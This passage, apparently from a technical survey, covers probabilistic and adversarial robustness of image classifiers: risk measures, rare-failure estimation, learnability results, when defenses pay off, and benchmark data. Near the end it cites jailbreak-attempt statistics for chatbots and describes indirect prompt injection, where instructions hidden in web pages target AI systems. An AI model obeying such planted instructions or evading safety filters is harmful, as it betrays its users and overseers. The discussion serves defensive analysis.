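With a smooth loss, there are several ways to give bad changes extra weight without looking only at the worst one. Suppose ten equally likely changes to an input produce losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. The average loss is 2 and the maximum is 8.

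Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the L^q norm of the loss:

( E[ L(f(x + δ), y)^q ] )^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the average. As q grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum counts.

The quantile at tolerance ρ is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the changes. In the example, the quantile at ρ = 20% is 2, because only two of the ten losses are higher. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), used above to average over the most vulnerable inputs, here averages the loss over the worst 20% of changes, which gives (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

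| Measure | Value | Value if the largest loss were 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 2 | 9.2 |
| L^q norm, q = 2 | 2.9 | 25.3 |
| L^q norm, q = 10 | 6.4 | 63.5 |
| Quantile, ρ = 20% | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| Maximum | 8 | 80 |

The quantile doesn't change when the largest loss rises tenfold, because it doesn't depend on how bad the tolerated failures are. That is acceptable if all errors are equally harmful, but not if the rare ones are disastrous.

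With the 0-1 loss, the quantile is 1 if fail(x) exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over inputs is the probabilistic risk. CVaR is fail(x)/ρ, capped at 1, so an input that fails on 0.5% of changes scores one half at a tolerance of 1%. The L^q norm is fail(x)^(1/q), which is 0.59 for the same input when q = 10. Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model, whereas ρ is the share of changes on which the model is allowed to fail.

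Even so, varying q can reveal differences that don't show up in the average or the maximum. Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under changes of up to 0.03 per color value. The table lists the average loss, and lower is better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
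| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Of the three networks, the noise-trained one is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one is best from q = 100 upward. The choice between them depends on how much weight to give rare, severe failures.

The average is hard to estimate when q is high, because a few extreme losses dominate it and random draws seldom include them. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.216 instead of 4.991. Rice and colleagues used path sampling, which starts from ordinary random changes and gradually shifts toward changes with higher losses. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

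### Estimating small failure probabilities

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* finds that one random change per test image is often enough to estimate the average failure probability over a whole dataset, because the errors in the individual estimates cancel out.

Checking that an input's failure probability is below a tolerated limit takes many randomly drawn changes. If the true probability were 0.1%, 3,000 independent draws would all leave the answer correct with probability 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. Zero failures in 3,000 draws therefore support a failure probability below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If one draw fails, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 draws in total. With no failures, supporting a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million draws, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

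Testing an input on too few random changes can make it look safer than it is. Robey and colleagues draw 100 random changes per image to measure average accuracy. An input that fails on 2% of changes would fail at most once in 100 draws about 40% of the time, and so appear to meet a 1% tolerance.

For rarer failures, a tester can use importance sampling, which draws more often from regions where failures are likely and then gives those draws less weight to correct for the oversampling. Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, because importance sampling works poorly in high dimensions. Multi-level splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to an error, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, which reaches zero when an error occurs.

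1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute the score for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, and make the lowest score among them the new minimum.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy through up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the minimum.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the minimum reaches zero, and multiply together the shares kept in each round.

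Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six rounds at 10% each. Without the random steps in the third part, the 10,000 changes would soon be copies of a few originals.

Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations, even with 10 billion draws. Where both methods worked, their estimates agreed closely.

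The result is less certain than the 3,000-draw calculation, which assumes only that the draws are independent. Splitting can give a wrong estimate if its small random steps don't explore enough of the region above the minimum. Splitting needed more steps for comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many dimensions as MNIST digits.

The method also needs a stopping point, because the true probability may be zero. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below e^(−250), or about 10^(−109), as zero. This cutoff would hide some inputs that an attacker could easily exploit. In the running example, an input at m = 0.25 fails under a random step of length 0.5 with a probability of about 10^(−194), although an attacker needs only half the budget to push it across the boundary. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable against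 an effective adversary.

### Training for a tolerance

The simplest way to train for random change is to add a fresh random change to every training image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* shows that this minimizes the average loss under random change and takes no longer than ordinary training, whereas adversarial training took about six times as long. Training a network to tolerate a set fraction of failures is harder because the quantile of the loss is neither smooth nor convex. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

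CVaR can be computed without sorting the losses. It equals

min { α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ }, with the minimum over all numbers α.

In the ten-loss example with ρ at 20%, α = 2 gives 2 + 0.7/0.2, which is 5.5 as before. The training method uses this formula for each batch of images:

1. Draw several random changes for each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise α for that image if more than a share ρ of the losses lie at or above it, and lower α if fewer do. Repeat this several times with new draws.
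3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed α.

Changes with losses below α don't affect the weights, so training concentrates on the share of changes with the highest losses. Finding α is a convex problem however complicated the network is, whereas finding the worst change is not. Updating the weights remains as difficult as in any other neural-network training.

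Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with uniform random changes of up to 8/255 per color value. The last three columns give the percentage of images for which no more than a fraction ρ of these changes caused an error.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% |
| With random noise | 94.21% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% |
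| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% |

At the 1% tolerance, CVaR training beat DALE, the best alternative, by 5.65 points and lost almost no clean accuracy, but the network classified only 0.71% of images correctly under attack. The advantage was only 1.8 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.2 points on MNIST.

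Part of the CIFAR-10 advantage may come from a weak baseline, because noise training did no better than ordinary training in this experiment. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, which used a different network and random changes of about the same size, noise training raised average accuracy under noise from 89.4% to 92.4%. Better-tuned noise training might also have narrowed the gap at the 1% tolerance.

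### A theorem on accuracy

Robey and colleagues also prove that tolerating rare failures can make robustness achievable with almost no added error. They assume two classes with normal distributions of equal spread in every direction, a linear classifier, and random changes drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is less than half the distance between the class means. For any fixed tolerance ρ above zero and up to one half, the gap between the lowest achievable probabilistic risk and the lowest achievable clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, but the gap does not vanish when ρ is zero.

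The running example meets these assumptions if its classes are spread this way. With steps of length 0.5 and a tolerance of 1%, the risk falls from 6.6% in three dimensions to 3.0% in 100 and 2.4% in 3,072, while the worst-case risk stays at 6.7%.

The theorem supports the claim that accuracy and probabilistic robustness need not conflict, but only because the robustness requirement gets easier to meet as dimensions are added. A random step of fixed length moves the input less and less in the direction that affects the classification, while the classifier itself becomes no harder to fool. To keep the requirement equally demanding, a developer would have to lengthen the random step in proportion to √d.

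### How many examples a learner needs

Another argument for tolerating rare failures is that learning may then require less data. Robey and colleagues prove that for any small number ρ₀, there is a class of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples, while learning with a tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The theorem shows only that such a class exists, and the class depends on ρ₀.

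Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) prove in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that other classes are hard to learn even with a tolerance. Their result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for rules of the form "answer yes above some threshold", because no such rule answers yes on a lower number and no on a higher one. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will lead to a rule about as good as the best in the class. The learner can also be "proper", meaning it always picks a rule from the class.

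This guarantee fails when the definition includes a tolerance. For every tolerance ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, Raman and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when the random changes are uniform over an ordinary ball.

The construction takes m points that are too far apart for their allowed changes to overlap, and labels them all 1. Around each point, every rule in the class wrongly outputs 0 on a region that contains exactly a share ρ of the random changes, which is just within the tolerance. Each rule also errs on a tiny additional region around each point in some selection, and the class has one rule for every possible selection.

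Slivers from different rules don't overlap, so the rules can't label any two inputs in all four ways, and the VC dimension is at most 1. But a sliver of any size pushes its point over the tolerance, so the class can produce every pattern of passes and failures on the m points. A rule's results on a small sample of these points therefore reveal little about its results on the rest. For any sample size, there is a class like this in which some rule has zero risk, yet a proper learner has at least a one in seven chance of picking a rule whose risk is above one eighth.

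The problem comes from the sudden jump in the loss at ρ, and smoother losses avoid it. Raman and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning under any loss that changes at a limited rate as the failure probability changes. One such loss is fail(x)/ρ capped at 1, which is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. A class can thus be unlearnable under the tolerance that Robey and colleagues define but learnable under a version of their training objective. The number of examples the proof requires grows roughly with 1/ρ², so a tolerance of 1% requires about 100 times as many as a tolerance of 10%.

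The other solution is to require the learner to do only about as well at tolerance ρ as the best rule does at some smaller tolerance ρ*. A proper learner then succeeds again, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly with 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

These theorems cover the hardest cases, and the slivers are far from anything a developer would choose. Results on real images are more favorable to random change. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 98.1% accuracy under noise on training images and 92.4% on new ones, a gap of 5.7 points. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 67.3% on training images and 40.1% on new ones, a gap of 27.2 points.

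### Wrong answers that pass the test

The formula P[ fail(x) > ρ ] depends only on the changed inputs, so it can miss an error on the original one. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, draw a classifier with a thin spike of the wrong class reaching exactly to a data point. The classifier mislabels that point, but nearly all random changes move it out of the spike. With ρ at 1%, an input that the model gets wrong still counts as a success if the model correctly classifies at least 99% of its randomly changed versions.

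Their correction adds the missing errors:

corrected risk = clean error + P[ the answer on x is correct, but fail(x) > ρ ].

The corrected risk can't fall below the clean error. In the running example, the correction makes no difference for tolerances below one half, because every input on the wrong side of a straight boundary fails on more than half of its random changes.

Robey and colleagues presented their framework as a bridge between ordinary and adversarial training, but Bungert and colleagues find that the original version doesn't quite connect the two. They replace the sudden threshold with fail(x)/ρ, capped at 1, and let ρ grow without limit. The original risk then falls to zero for every classifier, while the corrected risk approaches the clean error.

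At the other end, even a tolerance of zero differs from the worst case, because a random change has zero probability of landing on any particular point. Bungert and colleagues give an example with three data points on a line, holding 40%, 20% and 40% of the data. The left and middle points belong to one class and the right point to the other. The classifier is wrong exactly at the middle point and correct everywhere around the left one. Its corrected risk at zero tolerance is 20%, the lowest possible. But an attacker can move the left point onto the middle one, which raises the error to 60%.

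With uniform random changes, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk as ρ shrinks. Bungert and colleagues need the random distribution to also cover nearby data points to ensure that the best classifiers approach worst-case optimal ones. One solution is to draw half of the changes uniformly and half from actual data within the allowed distance.

### Which random changes

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that every number depends on the distribution of δ, which the developer chooses. The rows below show how much this matters in the running example, using the same classifier throughout.

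| Random change | Average error | Inputs that fail on more than 1% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length 0.5, all directions equally likely | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Independent normal noise on each number, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Independent normal noise on each number, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.7% | 20.1% |
| Length 0.5, straight toward or away from the boundary with equal chance | 3.7% | 6.7% |

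The first and last rows use changes of the same length, but the last gives exactly the worst-case risk. Real disturbances often lie between these extremes. A change in lighting shifts thousands of color values together, so it moves the image in one direction instead of spreading the change across all 3,072. If the model is sensitive to that direction, tests with independent noise will greatly underestimate how often it fails.

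Rice and colleagues drew 500 random changes per image and set q to 1,000, which gives nearly the highest loss among the 500. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, random pixel changes gave a loss of 1.2, compared with 18.1 under attack. Random flips, rotations, rescalings and crops gave 3.9, compared with 5.6 for the highest losses that a longer search found. Random draws can come much closer to the worst case here than with pixel changes, because only a handful of numbers describe a rotation and a crop.

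The size of the changes also matters. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network as it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1. It became more robust to random changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to random changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data.

Supporters can reply that the distribution of natural disturbances is at least measurable. An engineer can record a scanner's noise or drive a camera through a winter, but past attacks don't show what the next attacker will do. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* adds that the distribution doesn't have to be exact, as long as it covers every change the developer is worried about, and suggests training on stronger noise than expected. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of about 8/255 had an accuracy of 92.4% under that noise but only 76.0% under noise about three times as strong. A network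 trained on the stronger noise scored 88.1% under the weaker noise, about four points lower than the first network, and 89.9% under the stronger noise.

Recorded data may still miss the rare conditions that matter most. A winter of driving might include no ice storm, and a failure probability of one in a million means little if the developer's distribution omits a condition that occurs once in a thousand trips. Splitting can't correct this omission, however precise it is, because it estimates the failure probability under the chosen distribution.

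Disturbances can also persist, which the failure probability for a single frame does not show. Suppose a camera sees a sign in 30 frames and each frame has a 1% chance of an error. If the noise is independent in each frame, the chance that all 30 are wrong is 1 in 10^60. If the cause is dirt that stays on the lens, the chance may be 1 in 100.

Raman and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every distribution over the allowed changes, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. If the class of rules has a finite VC dimension and there are enough training examples, a learner that picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error on those examples will have a probabilistic risk at most slightly above the lowest worst-case risk in the class. But the developer has to go back to worst-case training, and if the lowest worst-case risk in the class is 40%, the guarantee only limits the probabilistic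 risk to slightly over 40%.

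## The case for weighing attacks by how often they come

Turning an error rate under attack into errors per day requires the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The fifth definition makes this attack share, π, part of the risk:

expected error = (1 − π) × clean error + π × error under attack.

In the running example, with π at 10% and the pointwise worst-case risk as the error under attack, this gives

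0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 6.7% ≈ 2.7%.

Three-quarters of these errors fall on inputs that nobody attacked. The formula also works with the other measures of error under attack. If attackers have a pooled budget with p = 1, the error rate under attack is 44.3% and the expected error is 6.5%.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) use this formula to decide whether a defense is worth adopting. Every defense they knew of lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Adopting one trades accuracy on ordinary inputs for accuracy on attacked ones, so the benefit depends on what share of inputs are attacked.

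### The break-even share

Let Δacc be the clean accuracy that a defense costs and Δrob the accuracy under attack that it adds. The loss and the gain are equal when

(1 − π) × Δacc = π × Δrob, which gives π = Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

If attacks make up less than this share of inputs, the undefended model makes fewer errors overall.

Samsinger and colleagues applied the rule to a well-known CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% with adversarial training. The break-even share of attacks was about 17%, which implies that the training raised accuracy under attack by about 39 points. For a faster kind of adversarial training, the break-even share was about 10%, but its designers' preferred version was the best choice only above about 30%.

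In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gave a threshold of 7.1% for a defense called ALP on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Another defense, M-PGD, had better clean accuracy than ALP and better accuracy under attack than the undefended model, but it was not the best of the three at any attack share.

Newer figures give a similar answer. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 94.85% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained one has 83.83% and 46.34%. The break-even share is

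11.02 / (11.02 + 46.34) ≈ 19%.

A variant of adversarial training that gives 87.55% and 44.77% breaks even at 14%.

These thresholds depend on how strong the attacks were. If a stronger attack halved the 46.34%, the break-even share would rise from 19% to 32%. In the extreme case, the test set attack can push the error under attack close to 100% for both models, so Δrob is almost zero and adversarial training is worthwhile at practically no share.

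A developer may know only that attacks are unlikely to exceed some share of inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proves a lower bound on accuracy for this case, which is 74.5% for the adversarially trained network when attacks are capped at 5% of inputs. A simpler argument gives a better bound. Expected accuracy falls linearly as the attacked share π rises, so it is lowest at the cap, at 82.0%.

### When errors under attack cost more

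The break-even formula counts all errors equally, which is rarely realistic. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, either voluntarily or under a court order. A criminal may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate, so the loss could be orders of magnitude larger.

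If an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

π = Δacc / (Δacc + c × Δrob).

For the CIFAR-10 networks with the 19% threshold, this gives:

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.024% |

The first row could apply to a spam filter, where one advertisement in the inbox does little harm but a lost job offer does a lot.

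The cost ratio matters as much as the attack share. The defense pays when

c × π/(1 − π) > Δacc/Δrob,

and the right-hand side is about 0.24 for these networks. When attacks are rare, π/(1 − π) is almost the same as π, so doubling the cost ratio has the same effect as doubling the number of attacks. A developer who measures the attack share carefully but guesses the cost ratio to within a factor of ten still knows the answer only to within a factor of ten.

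Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors are equally costly, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. They conclude that most companies shouldn't build one. But if an error under attack is 100 times as costly as any other error (c = 100), the same equation would justify a robust model that is only 47.3% accurate.

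The equal-cost figure also overstates how much clean accuracy a defense can lose, since real defenses fail to stop many attacks. With attacks at 1% of inputs, a defense that adds 46.34 points under attack can lose no more than 0.47 points of clean accuracy before overall accuracy falls. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost 11.02 points.

Raff and colleagues then add the cost of adversarial training, which they estimate takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. This cost is fixed, so it matters less the more inputs the model processes. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, an error under attack costs $100 and 1% of inputs are attacks. The adversarially trained network would save about 35 cents per input, so an extra $100,000 in training costs would pay for itself after about 280,000 inputs.

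If a defense doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, only the cost of defending counts against it. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a defense against attacks on training data. Accuracy on clean data is about the same with and without the defense, so the paper weighs only the drop in attack success against the cost of defending.

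### Attackers who respond to the defense

Comparing two models at the same attack share assumes that the choice of model doesn't affect how many attacks arrive. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat the share as a property of each environment. They tuned their adaptive detector with attacks making up half of all queries. When they removed the attacks without retraining the detector, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and they suggest retraining if the share changes. Goodfellow makes the same simplification in his lecture but notes that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks.

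Suppose attackers control up to 30% of the inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each attempt costs them $6 and each success earns them $10, so attacking is profitable only if more than 60% of attempts succeed.

| Model | Attack success | Profit per attempt | Attack share | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | $4.00 | 30% | 66.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 53.7% | −$0.63 | 0% | 83.8% |

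A developer who runs the adversarially trained model sees no attacks. Zero is below the 19% threshold, so under the break-even rule the developer should switch to the undefended model. After the switch, attacks rise to 30%, and under the same rule the developer should switch back.

The developer should instead compare each model at the attack share it would attract. How far this moves the threshold depends on how strongly attackers react. The table below shows the share that attackers reach while the undefended model is in use.

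| Effect of the defense on attackers | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 0.24% |
| Attack share falls in proportion to the success rate | 14.7% | 0.15% |
| All attackers leave | 11.6% | 0.11% |

Deterrence lowers the threshold by about half at most, much less than a hundredfold cost ratio does. Using the wrong attack share is the larger danger. In the example, the share was 0% with one model and 30% with the other.

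Part of the original rule still holds. If attackers can't reach more than 11.6% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful, the undefended model is better even if the defense would deter every attacker. The 19% threshold also remains correct when the defense doesn't change the number of attacks. Samsinger and colleagues expect this to be common, because attempts take few resources and attackers are rarely punished, so even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. The attack share then equals the largest share of inputs that attackers can reach, which the researchers think may be as low as 1%.

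Samsinger and colleagues also describe a balance for cases like the $6 example, where the attack is profitable against only one of the two models. The developer switches between the models at random, using the undefended one about 14% of the time, and attackers hold the attack share at exactly 19.2%. Both models then have the same expected error, so measuring the attack share gives no reason to prefer either. The researchers doubt that real systems would reach or stay in this state, since a small change by either side upsets it.

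A defense can even increase the attack share. Suppose a fraudster needs 1,000 successes and can try as often as necessary at almost no cost, while the network also receives 10,000 honest inputs. The fraudster needs 1,000 attempts against the undefended network, or 9% of all inputs, and about 1,860 against the adversarially trained one, or 16%. The fraudster gets the same 1,000 successes either way, but errors on honest inputs rise from 515 to 1,617. The defense would only do harm here, although an attack share of 16% might look like a reason to strengthen it.

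Attackers can also change their method. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy and computing costs across three network architectures, two training procedures and four attacks in several variations. It found that cheap attacks which researchers had dismissed as impractical could be worthwhile, such as a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker reuses on many images.

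In the $6 example, an attack that costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time would earn the attacker $1 per attempt against the adversarially trained model. Attackers would come back, but they would do far less damage than the strongest attack would. The error under attack should therefore be measured using the most profitable attack, and it may be well below the worst case.

Defenders rarely know what an attack would cost or earn the attacker. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) handles this by forecasting the attacker's choice. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs about the chance of detection, then uses them to simulate many attackers and works out the best move for each. The estimated probability of an attack is the fraction of simulated attackers who choose it. In the middle row of the table above, an attempt is equally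 likely to cost anything from $0 to $10, and all the simulated attackers attack the undefended network but only 54% attack the other.

The method still depends on guesses about the attacker, including what the attacker thinks the defender will do. Naveiro and colleagues admit that this reasoning can continue through many levels, and suggest stopping when there is no more information to use. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulation, drawing attack likelihoods and impacts from ranges to get a distribution of losses.

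A range for the attack share can be enough to decide whether to use a defense. If the share is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, it averages about 0.5%. With c = 100 and no deterrence, that average is above the 0.24% threshold, so the defense lowers the expected loss, even though there is an even chance that the share is too low to justify it.

### Measured attack shares

A mail service may know its spam rate, and a bank may know its fraud rate, but neither figure is the attack share. Much spam arrives without any change designed to fool the filter. The spam rate is an upper limit on the attack share if, as Naveiro and colleagues assume, attackers alter only malicious inputs. Counts of detected attacks are too low because they leave out attacks that fooled the system without anyone noticing.

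Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) report the largest count of attacks on chatbots in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model past its safety training. They classified 110,229 of 2.22 million conversations (5.0%) as jailbreak attempts, and a third of those as successful.

The 5% figure is rough. Creo and colleagues counted an attempt whenever software rated the user's messages as toxic, and a success when it rated the model's answers as toxic too. This method could miss a polite request for bomb-making instructions and include an angry user with no interest in jailbreaking. Some of the conversations also came from hacking events and from a site that encouraged people to share their wildest chats, so the percentage in ordinary use may be lower.

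The same data offer some evidence on whether attackers respond to defenses. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages remained about as toxic as before. Safer models did not noticeably discourage these users. But people risk little by typing insults into a chatbot, and a fraudster who pays for each attempt might behave differently.

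For chatbots, the break-even share can be far below 5%. In tests with advanced jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a filter cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses 0.05% of real traffic. If it blocks attacks as well as the first version did, and if every one of those refusals is a mistake, the break-even share is

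0.05 / (0.05 + 81.6) ≈ 0.06%,

or about one conversation in 1,600. Ordinary attempts fail more often than advanced ones, so the filter has fewer successes to prevent. Even if it prevented only 30 successes per 100 attempts, the threshold would be about 0.17%. The low threshold comes from the small cost to honest users, and it would fall further if a harmful answer did more damage than a mistaken refusal.

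AI systems that read web pages face another kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the system in a page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed cases on thousands of pages, most of them built from a small set of templates. The attack share for a given system also depends on which pages it opens, and attackers may favor the pages these systems visit most.

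Rare attacks are also hard to count. When Google scanned a public archive of the web, most of the pages it first flagged were harmless, including research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a real attack, and a detector finds every attack but also flags 0.1% of harmless pages. It would flag about 11 pages in every 10,000, so attacks would look about eleven times as common as they are. With a threshold as low as 0.24%, errors of this size can reverse the decision.

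The attack share can also change quickly. Daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*, a summary of Google's findings, reports that malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections were pranks, crude experiments or attempts to influence search results, but Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as automation makes them cheaper. At the same growth rate, malicious detections would triple in a year, so a developer who relied on a single measurement of the attack share could soon be on the wrong side of the threshold.

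## Whether resistance to random changes says anything about chosen ones

The break-even rule requires an error rate under attack. The largest comparison so far shows that networks that resist random noise often don't resist attacks, so developers can't rely on a noise test to estimate that rate. A noise test would be easier, because it involves no search for the worst change and its result doesn't go out of date when someone invents a better attack.

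### The PRBench results

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 222 models for the November 2025 version of PRBench, using 13 methods and seven image datasets. The ten architectures range from a network with 1.1 million parameters to a transformer with 307 million. The methods include ordinary training, several kinds of adversarial training, training on random noise, and the CVaR method, which concentrates on the random changes with the highest losses. A hybrid method called AT-PR generates several adversarial examples for each image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of other errors.

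Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are measured on all the test images, but probabilistic robustness is measured only on those the network classifies correctly without noise. Each of those images is randomly changed 100 times, and the score is the average share of changes that leave the answer correct. For CIFAR-10, the main noise setting changes each color value by a uniformly random amount of up to 8/255. The attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) with 10 or 20 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, and AutoAttack, the strongest of the set.

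These are the results for five versions of ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the time in seconds per pass through the training data.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 3 |
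| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 33.45% | 0.00% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 46.53% | 44.01% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 30 |

The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks differ in accuracy by half a point under noise and by 46 points under AutoAttack. The noise scores alone give no reason to expect that the noise-trained network would misclassify every attacked image while the adversarially trained one would classify nearly half correctly. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

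Larger networks show the same pattern. With uniform noise of up to 0.12 per color value, almost four times the main level, the ordinary ResNet-18 has a probabilistic robustness of 47%. A large pretrained transformer reaches 88% without any robustness training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is still zero.

The CVaR network's accuracy is 42% against 10 steps of PGD and 33% against 20, but the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack both reduce it to zero. Every image therefore had a change that caused an error, and 20 steps of PGD failed to find one for a third of the images. A researcher who had tested with PGD alone would have wrongly concluded that training on random changes gives some protection against chosen ones.

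### Errors that the noise score leaves out

Probabilistic robustness is measured only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the adversarially trained network's 99.63% excludes the 16% of images it gets wrong. Those errors also matter to a user who needs correct answers in noisy conditions. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all cases in which the network is right both before and after noise is added. The table shows this product for four levels of uniform noise and also includes a network trained on normally distributed noise.

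| Training | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Normal noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At the main noise level, even the ordinary network now beats the adversarially trained one by nine points. The network trained on normally distributed noise beats it at the first three levels and ties with it at the fourth. The adversarially trained network does better under strong normally distributed noise. At 0.12 it is right in 76.7% of cases, against 65.8% for the network trained on such noise. But all these networks trained with changes of at most 8/255, and a developer who expected noise of 0.12 could train on that instead.

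The same choice affects the comparison with Robey and colleagues, who found that CVaR training beat adversarial training when at most 1% of random changes may cause an error. In PRBench, adversarial training scores higher, with 98.0% against 92.6% for CVaR. Zhang and colleagues had changed the earlier measure to exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, because they don't consider steadily repeating a wrong answer to be robustness. They quote another paper's view that a misclassified image should have zero robustness, but scoring those images as zero would keep them in the average. With those images included, CVaR training scores 83.2% and adversarial training 82.2%, both below plain noise training at 89.4%.

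### Whether noise needs its own training

Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose the "bold hypothesis" that developers may have little practical need for methods that train specifically for probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already improves it. This is reasonable for a system that faces both noise and attackers, since adversarial training gives resistance to both in a single run, while noise training leaves the system defenseless against attack.

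The case for adversarial training is much weaker for a system that faces only noise. Noise training gives more correct answers at the main noise level and takes a tenth of the time. It also carries over better to new images. The ResNet-18's probabilistic robustness is 4.8 points lower on test images than on training images after noise training, and 11.4 points lower after adversarial training.

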